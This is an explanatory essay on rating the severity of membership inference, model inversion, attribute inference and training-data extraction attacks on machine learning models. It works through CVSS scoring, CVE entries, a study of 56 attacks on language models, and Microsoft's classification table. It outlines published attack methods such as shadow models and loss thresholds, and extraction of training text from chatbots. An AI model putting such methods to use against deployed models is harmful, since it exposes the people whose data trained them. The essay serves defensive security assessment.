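# Rating the severity of model inversion and membership inference attacks

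## What these attacks reveal and what a severity rating is for

In an inference attack on a machine learning model, the attacker tries to learn about the training data without opening it, by studying the model's predictions, confidence scores or, if accessible, internal parameters. Membership inference and model inversion are the best-known examples. A security team that receives a report of such an attack has to rate its severity, but the usual scales suit direct disclosure, in which somebody reads or copies the protected data itself.

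Suppose a hospital accidentally leaves a cloud storage folder of 10,000 patient records open to the public. Anyone who finds it can search, copy or sell the names, dates and diagnoses, which are as accurate as the hospital's own files. Now suppose the hospital keeps the folder private but trains a model on the same records and puts the model online. An outsider who already has a named person's details can enter them and infer from the response that this person was probably among the 10,000. The outsider then has one claim about one person, and it may be wrong.

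*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested something close to this second case. The researchers used a Google cloud service to train a model on 10,000 hospital stays from a public Texas data set. The model predicted which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. Their attack then sorted records into members and non-members of the training set. Of the records it marked as members, 65.7% really were. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the test used equal numbers of each. For more than 20 of the 100 procedures the figure was above 85%, so the evidence that a record was in the training set ranged from weak to fairly strong, depending on the patient's procedure.

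A claim that is only probably true can still do damage. *Model inversion and membership inference*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also uses a hospital model as an example. A membership inference attack on the model would not expose a person's record, but it would show that the person had sought care at that hospital within a certain period. If every patient in the training set had the same disease, membership would also reveal the diagnosis.

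### Four attacks and what each one yields

The terms have settled somewhat since 2016. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers four attacks on training data that matter here.

Membership inference means judging whether a given record was in the training data. Attribute inference means estimating an unknown field of a record from its known fields and the model. Reconstruction produces an approximate or exact copy of a training record. Property inference yields a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records in a sensitive class, rather than about any single person. The table gives an invented example of each, using the hospital model.

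| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the model gives away | What the attacker concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A named patient's full record | 97% confidence in the correct procedure | This record was probably in the training set |
| Attribute inference | The patient's age, sex and procedure, tried with each possible diagnosis | The highest confidence in the known procedure when the diagnosis is schizophrenia | The patient probably has schizophrenia |
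| Reconstruction | Every training record except one | Weights that only certain missing records would explain | An approximate copy of the missing record |
| Property inference | A batch of made-up records | Confidence scores for the whole batch | About 30% of the training records come from psychiatric wards |

In a membership inference attack (the first row), the attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training set. Reports that describe membership inference as "extracting patient data" are incorrect.

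Authors draw the boundaries between the four attacks differently. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) treats reconstruction as the general case and attribute inference as the version in which the attacker already has part of the record. This is useful because the severity of a "reconstruction" depends heavily on how much of the record the attacker started with. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy-enhancing technologies, classes both attribute and property inference as membership inference. This fits the definitions less well, because an attacker can estimate the share of psychiatric patients in a training set without determining whether any particular patient is in it. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, also merges two of the four. Its entry *Infer Training Data Membership* covers both single records and global characteristics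 of the data, so a rater who relies on the label alone will not know whether the finding has an individual victim.

NIST also uses the term "training data extraction" for attacks that use specific prompts to get a generative model, such as a chatbot, to output its training data. The result is a reconstruction, and when it matches the training text word for word, it is very hard to distinguish from a direct disclosure.

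### Why training leaves traces

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to bring its predictions on the training records closer to the right answers. The model can end up doing much better on those records than on new ones from the same population, which is called overfitting. An attacker looks for this difference. One of the most widely used membership attacks, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), needs only the model's loss on a record, which measures how wrong the prediction is. If the loss is below a fixed threshold, such as the average loss on training records, the attacker counts the record as a member of the training set.

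Shokri and colleagues used a more demanding method. They trained "shadow" models on similar data to imitate the target, and collected each one's outputs for records inside and outside its own training set. They then trained a classifier on those outputs to tell the two groups apart, and applied it to the target model.

Their results on shopping records show how much the leak can vary. They sorted customers into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 types and trained a model for each number of types, always on 10,000 records. Every model was almost perfect on its own training data. With two types, the model was also 98.4% accurate on new customers, and the attack did no better than chance, with 50.5% of its membership claims correct. With 100 types, accuracy on new customers dropped to 65.9%, and 93.5% of the attack's membership claims were correct.

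Overfitting explains only part of that. With more customer types, each response also contains more numbers for the attacker to use. The type of model matters too. One model from Amazon's service had a wider gap between training and test accuracy than its Google counterpart, yet it leaked less. The attack's median precision was 84% against Amazon's model and 94% against Google's. A rater therefore cannot infer severity from the accuracy gap, although a wide gap is a good reason to run the attack.

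The other cause is memorization, the tendency of neural networks to hold details of individual training examples in their parameters. This isn't always a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Vitaly Feldman that a model may have to memorize training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy on new data. This makes inference attacks hard to rate on scales originally developed for software bugs. A bug is a departure from what the programmer intended, and fixing it normally doesn't make the software less useful. Removing some of the leakage from memorization, however, may reduce the accuracy that the developer wanted.

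### What the attacker can see

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they know. A black-box attacker can send queries and see the answers, but knows little or nothing else. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Gray-box attackers fall in between; one might know the architecture but not the parameters. For rating severity, it helps to ask more concretely whether the attacker gets only labels, labels with confidence scores, or the weights (the learned parameters).

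Withholding the confidence scores reduces the leak but may not remove it. Shokri and colleagues tested this on a second hospital model, which they trained themselves. With full scores, the attack correctly distinguished members from non-members 83% of the time. Rounding the scores to one decimal place reduced accuracy to 81%. Returning only the most likely procedure reduced it to 73%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing, because the model's mistakes on members differed from its mistakes on non-members. Returning only the label worked better on the shopping data, where accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. A labels-only interface is therefore a reason to rerun the test with labels only rather than assume the leak is gone.

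Access to a model's weights gives an attacker more information. Researchers have recovered training examples of small neural networks from their parameters, and publishing the weights permanently gives everyone the opportunity to try. But many white-box demonstrations rest on assumptions that strongly favor the attacker. The reconstruction example in the table follows a real experiment in which the attacker knew every training record except the target. Vassilev and colleagues explain that such strong assumptions are meant to test a system against the worst possible adversary, and they describe black-box attacks as the most practical. A finding is nearly impossible to rate if it omits the attacker's access and prior knowledge.

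### Three meanings of "model inversion"

The term "model inversion" goes back to 2014, when *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues) used it for what is now called attribute inference. The attack predicted a patient's genetic marker using a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. In 2015, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart) extended the term to recovering a recognizable face from a face recognition model, given the person's name.

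That second attack recovers a typical member of a class. Shokri and colleagues point out that the picture is an average of the features that mark the class, and that it resembles a real person only because each class in a face recognition model consists of photographs of one person. When they tried the method on a model that sorts images into ten categories, such as airplanes and cats, the images it produced were unrecognizable. Inverting the hospital model this way would produce a blend of all the patients who had the same procedure.

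The third meaning of "model inversion" is the reconstruction of training data. *SoK* uses "model inversion" and "data reconstruction" as synonyms, and MITRE's *Invert AI Model* describes an attacker who reconstructs training data from confidence scores. Other papers use the term for more than one kind of attack. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) applies it to attribute inference and to the recovery of typical instances. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides it into data reconstruction, which includes attribute inference, and the recovery of a representative record for a class. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) has the broadest definition, which covers training data and any sensitive characteristics that the model represents. It adds that these attacks usually recover representative examples, attributes or part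 of the training set.

NIST now uses the second meaning. Vassilev and colleagues define model inversion as the reconstruction of class representatives and state that it cannot directly reconstruct the training data. *SoK*, published three months later, uses the term in the opposite sense. A reader who follows NIST would therefore take "we carried out a successful model inversion attack" to mean that no patient's record was reconstructed, while a reader of *SoK* would think that one may have been. To avoid this confusion, the report should name the result, for example "attribute inference of the diagnosis field, given age, sex and procedure".

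### What the rating decides

A severity rating is a short statement of how bad a flaw is, for people who will not read the full finding. Engineering teams use it to decide what to fix first. Companies with bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, commonly tie the payment to the rating. The rating also helps in deciding whether to tell customers, publish an advisory or involve lawyers.

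Inference findings complicate each of these uses. Repair often means retraining the model, which leaves it somewhat less useful. On their own hospital model, Shokri and colleagues found that moderate regularization, a penalty on large parameters that counters overfitting, cut the attack's accuracy from 83% to 66% and left the model as accurate as before. Stronger regularization cut the attack's accuracy to 52%, near chance, but the model's own accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. Whoever decides whether the leak justifies that loss will probably rely on the rating. If a bounty programme rates every finding zero when no file was stolen, researchers have little reason to report inference attacks. Rating these attacks as severely as a stolen database would mean paying the top rate for what may be a slightly improved guess.

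Severity describes the flaw itself, including what a successful attacker gains and, in many schemes, how much access and effort the attack takes. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is in a particular setting. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises organizations in its AI Exchange to evaluate risk by estimating likelihood and impact. Vassilev and colleagues similarly define risk by the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome. A membership leak in a model that a dozen hospital statisticians use on a closed network may be as severe as the same leak in a public app but carry far less risk. Raters who lower the severity because they think an attack is unlikely confuse it with risk, and their rating will mislead the next organization that deploys the model.

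Most severity scales rate damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. Confidentiality means that only authorized people learn protected information, integrity means that nobody alters data or behaviour without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. An inference attack changes no data and stops no service, so its impact rating depends entirely on confidentiality. CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 scale for software vulnerabilities, rates confidentiality impact as None, Low or High.

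The traditional sense of confidentiality fits these attacks badly. Vassilev and colleagues note that their field prefers "privacy" as the top-level term, and that a developer can keep the training data encrypted throughout training and still end up with a model that leaks. The hospital's folder stayed shut, but the outsider still learned something. By contrast, MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* puts membership inference and model inversion under "exfiltration", which security staff normally use to mean data leaving the premises. A rater will therefore choose None if they judge by whether the folder was opened, but lean towards High if they go by MITRE's heading.

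Neither choice depends on what the attacker learned. The NIST taxonomy has no threshold that would settle the matter, because Vassilev and colleagues consider acceptable risk too dependent on the application to make a recommendation. The following four questions are not part of the taxonomy either. They come from the differences between the attacks above, and anyone rating an inference has to answer all four.

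1. What does the attacker infer? It may be membership, a single field, a typical member of a class, a copy of a record or a fact about the whole data set.

2. How surely? An overall figure is not enough. The 65.7% for the Texas model concealed procedures for which the attack was right more than 85% of the time, and the patients in those groups bear most of the exposure.

3. How far does the inference go beyond the baseline, meaning what the attacker could have guessed without the model? Some of what looks like a leak is ordinary knowledge about a population. If a gene affects the dose of a drug, a patient's dose says something about the gene whether or not that patient was in the training data.

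4. With what harm to the people concerned? Shokri and colleagues attacked shopping histories and hospital stays with the same method. Few people would mind an outsider knowing that a shop had used their purchases to train a model, but the hospital records included diagnoses of schizophrenia and injuries from drug misuse.

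## What happens when the attacks are scored with CVSS

Most security teams would try CVSS first, since their other findings already have CVSS scores. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns and updates the scale. It released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023. Version 3.1, from June 2019, is still in use and has a formula short enough to work through by hand.

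People usually quote the base score, which describes the flaw itself and assumes a reasonable worst case across different deployments. To get it under version 3.1, the rater picks a value for each of eight metrics from a short list. Some metrics describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and others describe the damage. For an inference attack, the rater sets two of the damage metrics, integrity and availability, to None and grades only the third, confidentiality.

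### None, Low and High

The middle column of this table paraphrases the version 3.1 definitions. The right-hand column applies them to a membership finding, which the definitions do not mention.

| Level | FIRST's definition | A rater's case for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The component loses no confidentiality | Nobody opened the patient files |
| Low | The attacker gets some restricted information but cannot control what, or the loss is limited in amount or kind; the component suffers no direct, serious loss | The attacker learns one fact about each record tested |
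| High | The attacker gets everything the component holds, or gets only part of it but that part has a direct, serious impact | The hospital treats a single disease, so membership gives away the diagnosis |

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps these definitions almost word for word. It replaces "component" with "system", and raters now grade any loss in other systems separately. Raters who move to the new version therefore still have to decide which level an inference deserves. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, distinguishes inference about training data from direct data theft, but CVSS uses one confidentiality metric for both.

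A confidentiality score of None is hard to defend for an attack that works. FIRST defines confidentiality in terms of who gets access to information, and an outsider who learns that a patient probably stayed at the hospital has gained access to some information. None is the right score when the attack does no better than the baseline, as happened with the shopping model that sorted customers into only two types.

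A Low confidentiality rating fits membership inference better, though only in part. The attacker has considerable control over what they learn, because they choose whose record to submit. The loss is limited in amount, since each record yields one probable yes or no. But an attacker with 10,000 records can test all of them, and FIRST sets no numerical threshold for a limited loss.

The case for High depends on who suffers the "direct, serious impact". The definition's two examples are an administrator's password and a web server's private encryption keys, and losing either endangers the system itself. When a hospital model reveals a diagnosis, the model keeps running as before and the harm falls on the patient. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) notes, when discussing a server crash, that users do not count as components. Version 4.0 added a way to record harm to people, but it covers physical injury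 and applies to flaws that affect integrity or availability. A rater can still argue for High by reading "impact" broadly, and many privacy specialists probably would.

The levels don't account for the probability that the information is true. They are defined as if an attacker either obtains something or doesn't. The nearest thing to a rule about certainty is FIRST's advice to score only outcomes that the rater is confident an attacker can achieve. Following it, a strict rater could score the Texas hospital attack as None overall, but as Low or High for the procedures where it was most accurate. But the advice is about chains of consequences. In FIRST's example, an attacker gets an administrator's password from a web server but may have nowhere to log in with it, so the rater scores only the loss of the password. FIRST also sets no threshold of confidence, so two raters have no reason to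 choose the same one.

The rules are also unclear about the baseline. Raters should count only what the attacker gains through the exploit, which seems to mean comparing the result with the baseline, but they should also score the final state. For example, an attacker who starts with partial access to restricted information and ends with all of it gets High. Suppose an attacker is already 90% sure that somebody was a patient, and the model raises that to 95%. CVSS has no way to distinguish the small gain from the near certainty of the final state.

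### One finding, five scores

Suppose a researcher reports that membership inference works against the hospital's online model. Anyone on the internet can query the model without an account, and the attack requires no action from anyone else. In CVSS 3.1, the attack vector is therefore Network, and privileges required and user interaction are both None. Scope, which records whether the damage crosses into a system under separate access control, is Unchanged. The rater still has to choose values for confidentiality and attack complexity.

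Each choice has a constant. Network access, no privileges and no user interaction each count as 0.85. Attack complexity is 0.77 if Low and 0.44 if High. Confidentiality is 0 for None, 0.22 for Low and 0.56 for High. When scope is Unchanged, the formula is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

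Base score = exploitability + impact, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is 0, the whole score is 0. Because integrity and availability are 0 here, the impact simplifies to 6.42 × confidentiality. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 when attack complexity is Low, and 2.22 when it is High.

| Confidentiality | Impact | Score with Low attack complexity | Score with High attack complexity |
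|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.42 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41 | 1.41 + 3.89 = 5.30, so 5.3 | 1.41 + 2.22 = 3.63, so 3.7 |
| High | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 | 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, so 7.5 | 3.60 + 2.22 = 5.82, so 5.9 |

FIRST also attaches verbal ratings to the numbers. A score of 0 is None, 3.7 is Low, 5.3 and 5.9 are Medium, and 7.5 is High. The same finding can therefore receive any rating except Critical. The score doesn't depend on the attack's accuracy, so an attack that is right 51% of the time gets the same score as one that is right 99% of the time if the rater makes the same two choices.

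Those choices can affect whether a business complies with industry standards. According to FIRST, the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. If a shop's model fell under that standard, scoring an attack on it at 5.3 rather than 3.7 would put the shop out of compliance.

The constants in the impact formula are fitted values, not probabilities, although the formula combines them as if they were independent chances. FIRST's working group assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities, sorted the vulnerabilities into severity groups, and then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores matched the groups to within half a point. The 0.22 for Low comes from that fitting, so a rater who replaced it with a measured probability would no longer be using CVSS.

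### Attack complexity as a substitute for doubt

Raters who think 5.3 or 7.5 is too high a score for an unreliable inference may want to set attack complexity to High. The definition seems to support this, because Low complexity means that the attacker can expect "repeatable success", and an attack that is wrong a third of the time hardly sounds repeatable.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* reserves a High rating for Attack Complexity for attacks that depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control and take some effort to overcome. The attacker may have to collect configuration details or shared secrets, try repeatedly to win a race between two processes, or get into the network path between victim and server. Effort makes the attack succeed in all of these cases, but it does much less to correct a wrong inference. If the hospital model's scores make a non-member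 look like a member, resubmitting the record will normally return the same scores and lead to the same mistake, with no sign to the attacker that it is one.

The size of the adjustment is arbitrary too. Changing attack complexity from Low to High lowers the score in the example above by 1.6 points, whether the attack is barely better than guessing or almost always right.

The attack complexity metric can properly distinguish attacks that need a lot of preparation from those that need little. The attack by Shokri and colleagues requires similar data and a set of shadow models, so a rater could reasonably call its complexity High under version 3.1. The loss-threshold attack by Yeom and colleagues needs far less preparation, which favors Low. If raters also choose High when they doubt the result, readers can't tell from the score whether an attack is laborious or unreliable. The difference matters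 to a defender because publishing the code makes a laborious attack easier but doesn't make an unreliable one more reliable.

Version 4.0 removes most of the temptation to count statistical doubt as attack complexity. That metric now covers only getting around security measures, and FIRST states that it "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. Race conditions moved to a new metric, attack requirements, which covers deployment conditions that may make an attack succeed only occasionally. A rater might try to count statistical doubt there instead, but the same objection applies, because statistical doubt is unlike a race, which an attacker can rerun until they win.

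### How databases have scored similar cases

Few inference attacks have been scored with CVSS. The main public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists flaws in particular products, whereas most inference attacks appear in research papers about methods. Three published entries describe something close to an inference attack, but none involves membership inference.

CVE-2019-20634 concerns the email filter Proofpoint Email Protection. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect the scores that the filter left in email headers, use them to build a copycat model, and then write malicious emails that would score well. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 3.7 (Low) under version 3 and 4.3 (Medium) under version 2. The metric values in Secualive's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) all match those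 of the hospital example with Low confidentiality and High complexity. High complexity is reasonable because the attacker has to gather the scores and train a model before sending anything. The attack targets the model rather than its training data, but like membership inference, it works from outputs and produces an approximate result. How closely the copy matched the original had no effect on the score.

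*WS-2024-0010* (2024), an entry by the software security company Mend.io, describes an attacker who queries a language model to recover individual training examples. It rates the attack 6.2 under version 3 and 6.9 under version 4, both with confidentiality at None and integrity at High. These values mean that the attacker learned nothing secret and could alter data, the reverse of what the entry describes. The mistake is easy to miss because the formula weights confidentiality and integrity equally, so swapping the two values would leave the version 3 score at 6.2. But it matters to an organization that adjusts its scores to give confidentiality more weight, because the adjustment would leave this entry's score unchanged.

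The third entry, MITRE's *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), concerns vLLM, a program for running language models. Before version 0.9.0, vLLM responded faster when a prompt began with a chunk of text that it had already processed. By timing the first word of the response, an attacker could infer that somebody had sent the same text before. This is close to membership inference, except that the attacker learns whether text appeared in a recent prompt rather than in the training data. The entry scores 2.6, or Low, and its confidentiality impact is also rated Low. That rating adds 1.41 points, as in the hospital example. The total is lower because the rater judged that the attack is fairly complex and requires an account and some action by another user. Without those obstacles, the score would have been 5.3.

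Oddly, across the three entries, raters scored the recovery of whole training examples as no loss of confidentiality, but a hint about somebody's prompt as some loss. Three cases from different raters can't establish a pattern, but they show that a published score is a poor guide to how raters will score the next attack.

Independent second scores are also becoming rarer. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which used to add its own severity score to CVE entries even when the organization that issued the CVE number had already supplied one. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer do this routinely, after submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It also limited its detailed analysis to entries that meet its priority criteria. Users can still request a separate score by email. GitHub supplied the vLLM score, and in similar future cases the issuing organization's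 interpretation of "confidentiality" may be the only one on record. Anyone who disputes a rating therefore needs to check the individual metric values and who chose them, because a choice like Mend.io's isn't visible in the overall score.

### When guessing ends in a definite secret

CVSS can generally score flaws that involve guesswork or partial leaks. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System v3.1* (2019), a collection of worked examples, scores two famous ones.

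POODLE was a weakness in SSL 3.0, an old protocol for encrypting web traffic. It let an attacker steal a cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Malicious code in the victim's browser sends the server a request that guesses the cookie's first byte. If the server accepts the request after the attacker has altered it, the guess was correct. Otherwise the code tries another value. The code repeats this for each byte until the attacker has the whole cookie.

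POODLE is easy to score even though most individual guesses fail, because the server's response confirms each correct one. By the end, the attacker knows the cookie and knows that it is right. FIRST rates the confidentiality loss Low and gives a total score of 3.1, down from 4.3 under version 2. It rates attack complexity High because the attacker must be able to intercept traffic between the victim and the server, not because of the trial and error.

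Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let an attacker request up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time. The attacker had little control over the contents, which could be worthless or could include passwords and encryption keys. Under CVSS version 2, which had confidentiality levels of None, Partial and Complete, the flaw's confidentiality impact was rated Partial and its score was 5.0, but under version 3.1 the rating rose to High and the score to 7.5. FIRST justifies the High rating on the grounds that disclosing even a small part of the memory can have a direct, serious impact if it holds a private key.

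Heartbleed is the best precedent for rating an inference High, since it shows that the amount of information need not decide the rating. A single diagnosis could outweigh a large volume of trivial data. But the uncertainty in Heartbleed is only about what the next piece of memory will contain, and it is sensible to assume the worst case. An attacker who finds a key can test it, whereas an outsider who infers that a patient was in the training set has no such test, and may act on the claim or publish it without ever learning whether it was true.

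CVSS can handle reconstruction much as it handles Heartbleed when the attacker can check the result, as with a working password or a valid card number extracted from a language model. Research on text extraction has found exact copying of this kind. The comparison does not hold for an approximate record in which some fields are right and others are invented.

### Fifty-six attacks scored by language models

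In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) used CVSS and three other schemes to score 56 published attacks on language models, including inference attacks. The set contained eight attacks of each of seven types. They had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity propose the values, averaged the results, and reviewed the systems' reasoning themselves.

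All eight attacks in the "model inference" group, which the paper equates with membership inference, were rated High for confidentiality, with network access, no privileges, no user interaction and a changed scope. Only attack complexity varied, so six attacks scored 8.6 and the other two scored 6.8.

The scores are even higher than the 7.5 and 5.9 in the hospital example because Mansour Bahar and Wazan rate the scope as changed. They justify this by noting that attackers could use the extracted information against other systems or users. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with FIRST's advice to stop at an outcome the rater is confident the attacker can achieve.

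The ranking of individual attacks is more troubling than the overall level. One of the attacks scored at 8.6 is DE-COP, a method for detecting copyrighted content in a model's training data. It might typically find that a model was trained on a particular published book, which hardly threatens anyone's privacy. An attack that extracts training text from language models, listed in another group, scored 6.8. The extraction group averages about 7.5 and the membership group about 8.2, although Mansour Bahar and Wazan themselves describe extraction as slightly more harmful. The difference comes from attack complexity, which was rated Low more often for membership inference.

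They conclude that CVSS does a poor job of distinguishing between attacks on language models. For example, 55 of the 56 attacks had the same attack vector. Their suggested additions include an attack's success rate, which they concede is hard to measure, and whether the model was trained on sensitive personal data. Both would address gaps that the hospital example shows.

The evidence for the conclusion is weak. The scores come from language models, which Mansour Bahar and Wazan noticed tended to repeat values, so the low variation may reflect the models rather than a fault in CVSS. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores on another scheme, they asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed some of the numbers. They should not have done this in a study that measures variation, because the request itself can increase variation.

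They checked the method against nine ordinary software flaws with official scores, and the models matched the full set of CVSS values for seven. But those scores had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Success with ordinary flaws also doesn't show that the models can interpret "confidentiality" for an inference. The arithmetic is also unreliable in places. One jailbreak attack, which gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, has the same metric values as the Proofpoint flaw but a score of 5.4 instead of 3.7. The membership scores do follow from the formula.

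Some of the uniformity may also be justified, since eight attacks that all reveal membership might well deserve the same confidentiality level. The study can support a narrower claim, that raters who go by the type of attack will rate every membership finding High for confidentiality, whether it concerns a patient's record or a book. A repeat with experienced human raters would be more informative, but none appears to have been published.

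### What CVSS can be adjusted to do

FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The number of customers affected, financial losses and threats to life all lie outside its scope, and version 4.0 adds regulatory requirements and damage to reputation to these exclusions. FIRST expects organizations to account for them afterwards, so some complaints about CVSS fault it for omitting things it was never meant to measure. A worst-case technical score is still useful for an inference attack, because it records in a standard form whether the attacker needs an account, network access or somebody else's help. The exploitability half of the score works about as well for the hospital model as for any other online service.

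Organizations can also adjust a base score to their own circumstances with what CVSS calls environmental metrics. One of these, the confidentiality requirement, allows for harm to people. FIRST defines its High value as a likely catastrophic effect on the organization or on individuals associated with it, such as employees and customers. A hospital could reasonably include its patients. Under version 3.1, the High value multiplies the confidentiality constant by 1.5, and the Low value halves it. For the membership finding with Low attack complexity, the results are:

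| Base choice for confidentiality | Requirement Low | Requirement Medium (default) | Requirement High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| High | 5.7 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The adjustment is an improvement because it can give a hospital and a shop different scores for the same attack. It can't raise the score of a finding rated None, because any multiple of zero is zero. It also widens the disagreement between raters. For a hospital with a High requirement, the choice between Low and High confidentiality changes the score by 3.2 points, up from 2.2 without the adjustment. In version 4.0, the requirement defaults to High, so setting it can only lower the score.

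Other environmental metrics let an organization replace any of the original choices. If the hospital moved its model to an isolated network, it could change the attack vector from Network to Adjacent, which would lower the score from 5.3 to 4.3. It could also change confidentiality from Low to High if it knew that membership would reveal a diagnosis. This is a legitimate way to account for the data's sensitivity if the hospital explains its reasons. But the confidentiality metric has only three levels, and none of them reflects how often the attack is right.

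The report confidence metric in CVSS version 3.1 measures confidence that the flaw exists, and it reduces the score by up to 8% if the evidence is poor. It doesn't measure confidence in what an attacker infers. If a researcher publishes working code for an attack that is right 66% of the time, the flaw is fully confirmed and the score doesn't change. Even a rater who misused the metric to account for the attack's accuracy could lower a score of 5.3 only to 4.9.

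The most promising option is to record extra information alongside the CVSS score. FIRST sets out a standard method for extending version 3.1 with extra metrics and mentions privacy and healthcare as fields that might need them. A hospital could use this method to record an attack's accuracy, the baseline and the sensitivity of what the attacker learns, while leaving the official score unchanged. Version 4.0 also has supplemental metrics for context, which by design never alter the score. Both options give a careful reader the missing information, but they don't help when a bounty programme or dashboard takes in only the base score. Two organizations that write their own extensions may also measure different things. A shared scheme would avoid that inconsistency, which is part of the appeal of Microsoft's separate category for inference attacks and of AIVSS, a scoring system for AI.

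## Rating schemes that treat inference separately

Some organizations have written separate rules for inference attacks rather than rating them with CVSS. In 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* added a category called "inferential information disclosure" to the company's rules for rating flaws in its products. Ordinary information disclosure flaws "directly reveal the impacted data", while flaws in the new category let an attacker infer something about it. The open hospital folder would be an ordinary information disclosure flaw, and the outsider's query to the hospital model would fall under the new category. Raters therefore don't have to decide whether an inference counts as a loss of confidentiality, the question that causes CVSS scores to diverge.

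### Microsoft's threshold and table

Under Microsoft's current rules, a rater assessing an inference attack first decides whether an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". If not, Microsoft does not count the finding as a vulnerability in this category. If so, the rater bases the severity on the type of attack and the classification of the training data, using data classes from the company's rules for online services.

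| Attack | Highly confidential or confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Reconstruction | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Property inference | Moderate | Low | Low |

The scale has one higher level, Critical. Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy the attack is. Before any such adjustment, membership inference against the hospital model can only be rated Moderate or not a vulnerability. This leaves much less room for disagreement than CVSS 3.1, under which the same finding could score anywhere from 0 to 7.5.

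Microsoft doesn't explain the order of the rows, but it fits what attackers gain. Attribute inference and reconstruction give attackers data they didn't have, whereas a membership attacker already holds the record. The order works less well for a hospital that treats a single disease, where membership reveals the diagnosis. Rating that attack by its method gives Moderate, but a rater could argue for Important based on what it reveals.

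The data class also applies to the whole training set rather than to the inferred field. If the hospital's records are confidential, inferring a patient's blood type gets the same rating as inferring schizophrenia, provided both count as sensitive attributes.

No attack on training data can be rated Critical in this table. Microsoft does give that rating to the theft of a confidential model's weights, and to a prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input) that sends out another user's data without requiring a click. It rates reconstructing a confidential patient record as only Important. A technology company has good reason to guard its weights, but a hospital using the table might want patient records to rank at least as high as the model.

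### Where the categories overlap

The current rules limit the category to attacks that work through the model itself, for example through its normal query interface. If someone takes the data from a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft applies its ordinary disclosure rules instead.

This route-based definition conflicts with the 2023 wording when a chatbot outputs a training record word for word. The output directly reveals the data, which suggests ordinary disclosure, but it comes from the model, which suggests inference. The reconstruction row seems to classify this case as inference. If so, an exact copy receives the same rating as an approximate one that barely meets the accuracy threshold.

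Microsoft's table has no row for attacks that recover a typical member of a class. Microsoft defines reconstruction as recovering individual records, but its references for the reconstruction row include the 2015 face recovery work by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, which NIST doesn't count as reconstruction. If an attack recovered a blend of all the patients who had the same procedure, a rater following the definition would leave it out, while one following the reference might rate it Important.

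### What the threshold leaves open

Microsoft doesn't specify how much confidence or accuracy is sufficient. Accuracy usually describes an attack's average performance over many records, while confidence can describe a single claim about one person. If the threshold were 80% correct claims, the Texas hospital attack would fall below it overall but meet it for the procedures where the attack was most accurate.

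The rules also set no acceptable error rate, so they don't limit how many non-members an attack may wrongly flag. The table leaves out the number of people affected, so a leak that exposes ten patients gets the same rating as one that exposes ten million.

Once a finding passes the threshold, further certainty doesn't change its rating. If a rater sets the threshold at 70%, an attack that is right 69% of the time is not a vulnerability, while attacks that are right 71% and 99% of the time are both Moderate. Raters using this table would disagree about whether there is a vulnerability to rate, rather than about the level of harm, as CVSS raters do.

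Microsoft includes the baseline in only some of its examples. For reconstruction and property inference, it specifies that the result "would not have been possible without access to the model". The attribute inference example has no such condition, although the condition matters most there because an attacker can often guess a missing field from the known ones. A rater could reasonably apply the condition to all four attacks, but the rules don't require it.

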